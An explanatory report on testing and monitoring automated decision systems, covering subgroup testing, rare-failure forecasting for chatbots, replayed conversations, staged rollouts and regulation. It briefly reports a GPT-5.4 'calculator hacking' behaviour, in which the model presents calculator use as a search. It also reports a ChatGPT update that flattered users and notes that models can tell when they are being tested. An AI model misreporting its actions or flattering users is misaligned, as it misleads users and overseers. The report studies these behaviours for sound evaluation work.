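Testers can take some subgroups from discrimination law, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity, age and disability. These matter, but they would not have singled out families who fly home through Dublin. To find groups like that, testers can go through each piece of information the system uses and ask whose is likely to be missing, wrong or unusual. For travel records, that includes people who cancel trips or return by land. For fingerprints, it includes manual workers and people whose prints nobody managed to record. Charities and front-line staff often know which groups these are.

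Equipment can define a subgroup too. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to testing heart software, recommends comparing results by scanner manufacturer, type of ECG machine and image quality, as well as by age, sex and other illnesses.

Some failures follow patterns that nobody would think to test for. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem that differed only in names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came when the question contained the fraction 2/7. On another problem, a different model made 81% of its errors when an area was 35, because it kept multiplying 35 by 43 incorrectly.

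Slice discovery software searches for such groups automatically. It turns each test case, such as a photo, into a list of numbers describing its content, then clusters similar cases that the model tended to get wrong. A person looks at each cluster, or slice, and describes what its cases have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked how often those descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students slices from a model that detects objects in photos. The students described where they thought the model did badly, such as with broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

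| What the students saw | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Slices from a tool called Domino | 73% |
| Slices from a tool called PlaneSpot | 49% |
| A random selection of the model's errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only 25% of the slices from the two tools. A description that fitted most of the photos in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The researchers suspect that the tools pick out a group's errors and leave out the cases the model got right, which makes the model look less accurate on that group than it is.

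Many newer tools use a language model to write the descriptions, which may not match the real cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models that first identify concepts people understand, such as dark skin or an asymmetrical mole, and base their diagnosis on those. It can change one concept and test whether the diagnosis changes. It found known failures better than earlier tools did, but it works only with models built this way.

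Slice discovery also can't find what the test data barely contain, as *GH-ESD* (2025) points out. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that the field has no standard way to evaluate these tools and no true list of slices to compare their results with. Any slice they find therefore needs further checking. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) says testers should keep the search for failing groups separate from the test that confirms them. They can do this easily by searching one half of the data and checking the findings on the other half.

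### Test more people from small groups

A random sample of 30,000 people contains only about 300 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. The tester can instead choose 15,000 members of that group and 15,000 other people. If the system then fails 3,000 of the group's members and 75 of the others, its failure rate is 20% for the group and 0.5% for everyone else.

| | Failures among 15,000 tested | Error rate (95% interval) | People affected in a population of 10 million |
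|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 3,000 | 20% (19.4–20.6%) | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 75 | 0.5% (0.39–0.63%) | 49,500 |

Half of the people tested came from the small group, so the combined rate of 10.25% is far too high for the population. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the population corrects it to about 0.70%. Oversampling reduces the small group's margin of error from about 4.5 percentage points to 0.6, while the margin for everyone else grows only from 0.08 to 0.11.

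Kim and colleagues used the same method to measure very rare errors. With randomly chosen questions, it takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Their software learned which names and numbers caused errors, asked about those more often, and gave each resulting error less weight. If a fraction appears in 1% of ordinary questions but in half of the test questions, each error on a question containing it counts as 0.02 of an error. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It also distinguished between models that ordinary tests could not tell apart. On one problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

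The software must find some failures before it can target its search for more, and the researchers left out problems where they saw too few failures. Reweighting also requires knowing each group's share of the population. An agency can look up how many of its claimants are over 65, but it may have to estimate how many have worn fingertips. The people it recruits for the test must resemble the rest of their group. Volunteers who can travel to a test centre may find a fingerprint reader easier to use than people who are too frail to come.

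### Report every group, including the tiny ones

The published results should give each group's error rate with its confidence interval, name the group with the worst result and state how many people the errors would affect. The count is needed because readers can easily skim past "an error rate of 20% in 1% of the population", which means 20,000 people in a population of 10 million.

Comparing error rates between groups can reveal a gap but not its cause. The earlier wage check wrongly flags 1% of honest people with one job and 3.9% of those with four. If 40% of claimants in a city have four jobs, compared with 10% in the countryside, and everyone else has one, the check will wrongly flag 2.2% of honest people in the city and 1.3% in the countryside. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025)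 suggests also comparing groups after reweighting them to have the same mix of circumstances. Here the gap would disappear because it comes from the number of jobs people have, so the agency should look at how employers report wages. But city residents would still be wrongly flagged more often, so the agency should use the unadjusted rates to measure harm.

A good test result for a small group can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model seemed to work much better for Black patients, who were less than 5% of the sample, than for white patients. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics.

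*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that testers often leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Partial pooling lets testers keep these groups separate. It moves each group's estimated error rate towards the average for all groups, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose the average rate is 2% and the groups' true rates typically differ from it by about two percentage points. A simple version of the method is then equivalent to adding 50 imaginary people, one of whom the system fails, to each group's results.

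| Group | Failures | Rate from its own data | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 ÷ 60 = 5.0% |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1 ÷ 60 = 1.7% |
| C | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 201 ÷ 1,050 = 19.1% |

Pooling keeps two unlucky results from making group A's error rate look extremely high, and ten lucky ones from making group B's look like zero. In the structured regression study, a method that also uses data from other groups to estimate each group's rate was considerably more accurate than calculating each rate separately, and it was usable for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) also estimates all the groups' error rates together.

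Pooling can hide the failure a safety test is meant to find. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of methods for estimating test scores in small groups of students, found larger errors when a tiny group differed from the data pooled with its own. Group A's own data are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The pooled interval is about 1% to 12%, so it would exclude the true rate if that were 20%. An agency can use pooled rates to decide which groups to test further, but should not use them to declare a group safe.

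Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the system works properly for all 20 groups tested, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. If a group's true error rate is 0.5%, two failures among ten people would happen by chance about once in 900 tests. That result would still be statistically significant after correcting for 20 groups, but not for 100.

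A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups a tester flags. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, a study of software that detects heart attacks, tested whether each diagnosis code in the patients' records was unusually common or rare among the model's errors. It highlighted the codes that passed at a false discovery rate below 1%.

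*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out that corrections for testing many groups require stronger evidence but leave each group's estimate unchanged, whereas pooling also reduces exaggerated estimates. Neither is needed when every group must pass before launch, because a group whose error rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other groups the agency tests.

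### Test the whole process

An accurate check can still harm people through the steps that follow it. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1,000 people who are entitled to their payments. The agency's letter reaches 900 of them, 700 reply in time and reviewers clear 600. The other 400 lose their payments. Reducing wrong flags by a tenth would prevent about 40 of those losses. If the agency instead phoned the 300 people who had not replied in time, reached half of them and cleared them at the same rate as those who replied, about 129 more people would keep their payments.

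To test all of this, the agency could recruit several hundred volunteers who are entitled to payments, and guarantee that they will be paid. The group should include people without a phone or a fixed address, and people who have trouble reading the language the letters are written in. After the volunteers enrolled, the agency would deliberately flag some of them and send them its real letters. Others would try to collect a payment after their fingerprint failed. Testers would count how many kept their money, how many needed the fallback or an appeal, and how long each correction took.

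A trial should use the staff who will do the work after launch, with the same training and workload. HMRC's pilot relied on experienced staff who were unavailable for the rollout. A trial with 200 flags also can't show what happens when 20,000 arrive in a week, so the agency needs to measure how many cases its staff can clear each day and compare this with the number it expects.

This kind of test is better at finding a broken step than at proving a process is safe. If 300 volunteers all kept their payments, the true failure rate could still be 1%, or 100,000 people in 10 million. Volunteers also know to expect a letter, so they are more likely than other people to open it. An appeal may take longer than the trial, so testers should report unfinished cases separately instead of assuming they will turn out like the finished ones.

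### Launch only what passed

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. For a benefit check, the configuration includes the software version, threshold, data sources, forms, letters, order of steps and staffing level. For a face search, it includes the size of the database, so a test against 180,000 photos is not enough to approve a search of 19 million. The operator should record all of these and require a new test before anyone changes them. After its pilot, HMRC moved its payroll check and lengthened its form, and no senior official was responsible for approving the changes.

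A chatbot's behaviour can change even when the model's name does not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked unwanted behaviour across several versions of ChatGPT. The rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI had updated the model's standing instructions or made other adjustments.

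Repeating every test after every small change would be too slow, especially for urgent security repairs. A faster check is to run the old and new versions on the same million past claims. If the two versions disagree on only 400, staff can investigate those to see whom the change would hurt. This comparison works well for fixed rules and data matching. It is harder for a chatbot, which may word each reply differently, and it can't detect a problem that both versions share.

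### Forecast failures too rare to see

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing, given the mix of tasks it will face in real use. If each task has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a model has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failing, but only a 37% chance of completing 10,000. A company expecting millions of questions needs to estimate failures that may never appear in its tests.

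Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast rare failures. Suppose an agency's chatbot sometimes invents a phone number, and the agency has 1,000 test questions. If it asks each question once, it may see no invented numbers. It therefore asks each question 500 times and records the share of replies that contain an invented number. For most questions that share will be close to zero, but for a few it will be higher.

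The riskiest question in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small set, and Jones and colleagues found the increase fairly predictable. If *p* is the highest chance of a bad reply that we expect for any one of *n* questions, −ln(*p*) shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In the next table that factor is 0.65.

| Number of questions | Chance of an invented number for the riskiest question | −ln(*p*) | Source |
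|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.61 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.00 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 14% | 1.95 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 28% | 1.27 | Forecast |

The real method uses more than two measurements. It gives each question a score of −ln(−ln(*p*)), takes the ten highest scores, and plots each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line and extends it to larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot.

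The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for information that a model should refuse to give. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests that forecast the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error there, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

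A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a company can still use the forecast to judge whether to expect one bad reply or thousands. The method's main assumption is that test queries resemble real ones. It also relies on only ten scores, so an unusual set of test queries can distort the forecast. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues saved time by calculating the model's probability of producing one particular text, which leaves out other replies with the same meaning.

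Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives rare bad replies. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives bad replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain bad reply, each such reply counts as a hundredth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and outside testers of commercial chatbots rarely have that access.

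Their results also show that the main assumption in Jones's method is fragile. Rewording a query without changing its meaning could change the chance of a bad reply by several orders of magnitude. A developer whose test questions are tidier than its users' questions could therefore get a badly wrong forecast.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior using only a model's replies. They split a rare event into more common steps. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. At each step, the software generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers so far. It needed as few as 200 replies to estimate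 how often models ramble or repeat themselves. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often these behaviors would occur in real use. They are more useful for comparing models.

For even rarer events, the methods disagree. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Some methods often returned zero, while another tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that testers may prefer the high estimates if they are worried about a catastrophe, or a less biased method if they are worried about wasted investigations. Nobody has yet shown that these estimates work for the largest chatbots.

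### Replay real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes identifying information, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Software then grades the new replies for unwanted behaviour to forecast how the model will behave after launch. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks these forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations.

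OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations across four versions of GPT-5. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the forecast missed mainly because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's working conditions closely enough.

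A simple alternative to replaying conversations is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. Across all 20 behaviours the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4, replaying was no more accurate overall than this assumption. But it was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a launch test most needs to find. Replaying would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, although the researchers established this only afterwards.

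Replays are also harder for a model to identify as tests, and identifying a test could change how it behaves. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of ordinary tests.

Outside testers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In 95% of cases, their estimates were within about a factor of 11 of the real rates. The estimates were much less accurate for behaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, which are rare in the old conversations.

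OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can miss harm that builds up as a user and a chatbot respond to each other. The company left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. It says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Which tests would have caught the documented failures?

| Failure | Test that could have caught it | What testers would have found |
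|---|---|---|
| Lost rations in Jharkhand | Whole process | Households with no linked Aadhaar number could not try a fingerprint |
| HMRC's wrongful suspensions | Limit on harm, then a frozen configuration | 1,411 wrongful suspensions in the pilot, and more after the payroll check moved |
| Wrong flags in Northern Ireland | Subgroups based on travel routes | 101 of the pilot's 129 matches were wrong |
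| Michigan's false fraud findings | Whole process | Questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used |
| Robodebt's false debts | Subgroups based on work patterns | Averaging created debts for people with irregular earnings |
| UK police face searches | Results by sex and ethnicity together | Black women had far more false matches than white people |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Replayed conversations, graded for flattery | The new model probably validated users' doubts and anger more often |

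The table benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to choose the right subgroup after it has been harmed. The evidence is strongest for HMRC and the police searches, where the numbers come from actual tests, and weakest for ChatGPT's update, because nobody has published a replay of that model.

A test also can't make an operator act on the result. Police chiefs knew their face searches were biased when they went back to the lower threshold. The Dutch tax authority interpreted the law as requiring it to demand whole allowances back over small gaps, so an accuracy test would have shown the rule working as intended.

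Other failures did not exist until after launch. Some ration dealers in Jharkhand had customers confirm by fingerprint that they had received more grain than they were given. A trial in which dealers behaved honestly would not have revealed this. The bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025 appeared in a system that had been running for years. Some failures are too rare for any of these tests to measure reliably. If a chatbot handles a billion messages a day, a failure at OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 would happen about 5,000 times a day.

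## What must be measured during and after launch, and what do the rules require?

Operators can count failures this rare only while the system is running, and some failures begin long after launch. If a large employer changes its payroll software and starts reporting wages a week late, a benefit check that passed every test may begin to flag that employer's workers. Operators therefore have to keep measuring failures for as long as the system runs. How they launch it determines how much they can learn and how many people its mistakes hurt in the meantime.

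### Running silently beside the old process

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a new system processes live cases while staff keep using the old process and never see the new system's results. If the system checks benefit claims, nobody loses a payment because of its mistakes.

Hospitals already test AI with its output hidden. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that read chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service without showing radiologists its findings. Reviewers later examined the findings and used them to choose the software's settings. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months to predict how long each child would stay. The researchers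 compared the hidden predictions with the actual stays, month by month.

Live cases can reveal problems that old data miss. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists as examples a different mix of patients, variation in how staff take images, and the way work is organised. It also includes subgroup comparisons among the core requirements at this stage.

But a silent trial can't show how people respond to the system. Hiding the X-ray findings protected patients from automation bias, so the trial could not measure how often radiologists would have followed a wrong finding. A silent benefit check sends no letters, so it can't show how many people would fail to reply. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which cost more but measure what happens to patients. Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways,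 and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them.

### How many early errors should stop a rollout?

A staged rollout starts with a small share of people and expands only if the measured harm stays below a set limit. For example, the agency with 10 million claimants and a limit of one wrongful suspension per 10,000 people could start with 50,000 claimants. A system exactly at the limit would wrongly suspend five of them on average.

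If the agency looks at the results only once, at the end of this stage, the Poisson distribution gives a simple rule. A system at the limit would wrongly suspend ten or more people only about 3% of the time, so ten or more errors are a good reason to halt. It would wrongly suspend one or none about 4% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to widen the rollout. With two to nine errors, the agency should stay at 50,000 people and collect more data.

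In practice, managers will check the results every week, and each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to trigger a false alarm. With the most common kind of statistical test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time on a single check, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and 20 checks to about 25%. Repeated checks also make it easier to approve a bad system, because an agency that keeps checking until the results look good enough may expand the system's use during a lucky week.

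Sequential tests avoid this problem. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI after launch, traces them to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1945. The agency can use a simple one, a running score that starts at 1. Each wrongful suspension multiplies the score by 3, and each person checked who is not wrongfully suspended reduces it by 0.02%. The agency halts the rollout if the score ever reaches 20.

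The score measures how much better the results fit a rate of three in 10,000 than the limit of one in 10,000. If the true rate is at the limit, the expected score stays at 1 however long the test runs. Because the score is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if managers check the score after every case.

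The agency can use a second score to decide when to widen the rollout. This score also starts at 1, but each wrongful suspension divides it by 5, and each person checked and not wrongly suspended raises it by 0.008%. It compares a wrongful suspension rate of one in 50,000 with the limit, and the agency widens the rollout when the score reaches 20.

| People checked | Errors expected at the limit | Halt at, with one look | Halt at, with constant looks | Widen at or below, with constant looks |
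|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | Too early |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Too early |
| 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 | Too early |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 | 3 |

Because the agency can check the results at any time, it must see a few extra errors before it halts the system. A very bad system would still be stopped quickly. At the error rate in HMRC's child benefit pilot, the third wrongful suspension would come after about 425 people on average, and three errors among the first 1,500 people are enough to halt. A system with an error rate three times the limit would run for roughly 25,000 people before it was halted, while one at a tenth of the limit would be cleared to expand after about 47,000.

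### When the truth arrives late

These figures assume the agency learns of each mistake at once. HMRC took about seven weeks on average to restore a wrongly suspended payment. If an agency adds 5,000 people a week and learns of its mistakes seven weeks later, another 35,000 people will enter the rollout before it can react. At the pilot's error rate, it would wrongly suspend payments to about 250 of them.

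The agency therefore needs a cap on undecided cases as well as a stopping rule. If it allows only 200 open suspensions at a time, it can't wrongly suspend more than 200 people before it learns whether any of the suspensions were wrong. HMRC's second rollout worked a little like this, since it began with only 50 new cases a week.

A running score also becomes slow to detect a new fault after a long period without errors. After 100,000 people and no errors, the first score would have fallen to about two billionths. If a software update then broke the system, the score would reach 20 only after 21 wrongful suspensions in quick succession. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that three would be enough. The drawback is an occasional false alarm over years of use, because the 5% guarantee no longer covers the whole period.

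Other sequential tests look for changes in the incoming data, which can give a warning before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. Many such changes are harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a method that responds only to changes that make a system perform worse, so harmless ones do not trigger a costly intervention. It adds that organisations have not yet used sequential methods to judge whether they have enough evidence to keep relying on a system.

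The agency should also keep a separate score for each subgroup. With 20 groups, raising the halting score from 20 to 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The rollout would then stop for a group after six wrongful suspensions in quick succession, instead of three.

### Choosing the order at random

An operator that launches in stages has to decide who goes first. If it chooses at random, the people still waiting become a fair comparison group at little extra cost, as they did in Jharkhand.

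Suppose the share of claimants who miss a payment rises from 3% to 4% in the areas that receive a new system. Over the same months, a postal strike raises it from 3% to 3.8% in the areas still waiting for the system. The system is responsible for about 0.2 percentage points, but someone who compared only before and after would attribute the full point to it. If the economy improved during the launch, the same comparison might make a harmful system look harmless.

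Operators often launch first in the best-prepared offices, which makes the early results look better than the later ones will be. Randomizing the order of the offices prevents this, but only if there are enough of them. People served by the same office tend to have similar results, so 10,000 people in ten offices provide much less information than 10,000 in a hundred. If the correlation within an office is only 0.01, the earlier formula for repeated samples gives an effective sample size of about 910 people for the ten offices and about 5,000 for the hundred.

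As in Jharkhand, the comparison should rely on a survey, because the system's own records leave out people who gave up before it recorded anything.

### Auditing both flagged and unflagged cases

Once everybody is on the new system, no comparison group remains, so the operator has to sample its own decisions. In a random audit, investigators recheck randomly selected cases using evidence from outside the original record. The number of cases they need depends on how rare the mistake is.

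Flagged cases are cheap to audit. The national agency's check had a precision of 31%. To measure that to within three percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the agency needs

*n* = 0.31 × 0.69 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 910 cases

At 20 minutes per case, one caseworker could do this in about ten weeks. The formula does not include population size, so a country with 100 million claimants needs no more cases than one with 1 million.

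Auditing unflagged cases takes far more work, because only about one in 2,000 of them is an ineligible claim that the check missed, or 5,000 in total. To estimate that total to within half of its true value, the audit would have to find about 15 missed claims. That would take roughly 30,000 investigations, or a year's work for six caseworkers. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many investigations.

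The agency can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. If 4,000 of the missed claims were among the 200,000 that scored just below the threshold, investigating 3,000 of those 200,000 would find about 60. Investigating another 3,000 from the remaining 9.66 million would probably find none, but by the rule of three, that group could still contain almost 10,000 missed claims. This approach therefore measures missed claims near the threshold well but provides little information about people the check never suspected.

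When a system denies people something, the people it harms by mistake are among those it flagged. The audit must include flagged people who never complained, even if finding them takes several phone calls or a visit.

### Why appeals mislead

A count of successful appeals misses many mistakes, and it misses a far larger share of them in some groups than in others. In the next table, an agency wrongly stops payments to people with and without a stable address, and 90% of the appeals against those stops succeed.

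| | Stable address | No stable address |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Share of those people who appeal | 40% | 5% |
| Successful appeals | 1,620 | 135 |
| Wrongful stops per 1,000 people | 5 | 30 |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 people | 1.8 | 1.35 |

People without a stable address face six times the error rate of people who have one. They suffer 40% of the mistakes but win only 8% of the successful appeals. An agency that used appeals to decide where to look for problems would wrongly conclude that this group was safer than others and look elsewhere.

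Better access to appeals can also make the check look less accurate. If a charity helped people without a stable address to appeal as often as everybody else, their successful appeals would rise from 135 to 1,080, although the check had not changed. A manager with a target for reducing successful appeals would have a reason to refuse the charity's help.

Complaints are still useful as an early warning. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes collecting people's reports of harm and running sequential tests on them to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. It compared several tests, including one based on betting, much like the running score above. That test was slower to raise an alarm than a standard approximate test, but it kept its statistical guarantee and identified the groups that suffered more severe harm. The paper does not settle how people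 would use such a reporting system in practice. If people without a stable address rarely file reports, no test applied to the reports can correct for their missing reports.

### Correction times and overrides

An agency that measures correction time usually counts from the day an appeal arrives. If it wrongly stops a woman's payment on March 1, and she notices on April 1, appeals on May 1 and gets her money back on May 15, the agency will record a correction time of 14 days, even though she went without the payment for 75 days.

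The agency should measure the time to correct a mistake from the day the mistake was made, and keep counting for people whose cases are still open. It could report what share of wrongly stopped payments, including those found by the random audit, it had restored after one week, one month and three months.

Operators should also count how often staff override the system, and compare that rate with the error rate found by the audit. If 69% of flags are wrong but caseworkers clear only 20% of all flags, they miss at least 71% of the wrong ones, even if every clearance is correct. Without the audit, an override rate of 20% could mean that caseworkers are clearing most of the wrong flags or hardly any.

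A more direct test is to plant known mistakes in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers clear 60 of 100 planted wrong flags about one group but only 30 of 100 about another, human review is putting the second group at a disadvantage. The agency must make sure that no real person loses money because of the test.

Overrides can also reveal persistent errors. If a ration dealer records which household each override was for, the records show who needs a different way to collect food.

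### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed testing rules of this kind, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

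The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but it lets them choose the thresholds. Providers must also examine their data for bias, declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and design it so that people can override it, though the Act does not require anyone to count the overrides.

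The Act's requirements on subgroups are weaker than they first appear. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could argue that an average is enough, and the article doesn't specify who decides when group figures are appropriate.

After launch, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*. This duty excludes sensitive operational data held by the police, so a provider of face search software might never see the mistakes that matter most. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that providers still need a plan, but the Commission will now issue guidance instead of a template, due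 by September 2, 2027.

The Act also sets minimum record-keeping requirements for systems that identify people from a distance. The records must include the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. An auditor could use them to trace a wrong match. But they would be little help in finding people the system missed, because the minimum does not include images that produced no match.

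### US federal agencies

In the United States, a memo from the White House budget office, OMB, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as eligibility for benefits or the identification of suspects. The memo is dated April 3, 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025), and agencies had a year to comply.

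An agency must test such a system before launch, assess its expected effects, monitor it afterwards and give affected people a timely human review. If a system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. The memo does not require error rates for subgroups or a count of people harmed, and it sets no specific time limit for the review.

Two exemptions weaken the memo. Agencies may run pilots of "limited scale and duration" without following all the practices, though they must still apply them where practicable. HMRC's pilot covered fewer than 3% of the families receiving child benefit and still wrongly suspended payments to 1,411 of them. The memo also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. A federal version of MiDAS or Robodebt would probably be exempt, although their fixed rules did far more damage than many machine-learning models.

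### UK plans for police facial recognition

Under plans the Home Office announced on November 4, 2026, independent testers would have to check police technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that refuses to comply. A legal code of practice would set the detailed standards.

Testing for bias implies measuring a separate error rate for each group, but the government has not said whether testers must combine categories such as race and sex. They would have to do so to find the current search's high error rate for Black women. The government also has not announced a duty to count wrongful stops or arrests.

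The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the rules will extend to other public bodies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the direction in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a technology works well enough and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on November 17. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a separate parliamentary investigation of police technology.

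### The ISO standard

The international standard on demographic differences in biometrics requires the most detailed figures. According to ISO (2024), it sets requirements for reporting each group's recognition errors and failures to enrol. BSI's *Information technology biometric performance testing and reporting* states that the standard covers systems already in use as well as laboratory tests.

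A standard of this kind is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It also covers only demographic groups, so a tester could comply without considering people with worn fingertips. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 19795-10* (2024) lists the standard as due for revision.

| | Subgroup error rates | Number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Only "when appropriate" | Not required |
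| US federal memo | Not required | Not required |
| UK police plans (no bill yet) | Tests by age, gender and race | Not announced |
| ISO biometric standard (voluntary) | Required | Not required |

None of the four requires an operator to publish how many people it has harmed. The Digital Services Act requires error rates for each language, which come closer to what a subgroup needs but are still rates, not counts. An operator that knows its error rate and its number of decisions can usually estimate the count in a minute.

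### Objections to measuring this much

An audit that checks 910 flagged cases in each of 20 subgroups, plus 30,000 unflagged cases, would occupy about ten caseworkers for a year. The national agency already needs about 30 to review the flags from a single run, so the extra work is modest for an agency of that size. The same audit would be far out of proportion for a town with 10,000 claimants, where the check would produce only about 145 flags. Small operators that use the same software could share an audit of it, but each would still have to check its own records and letters.

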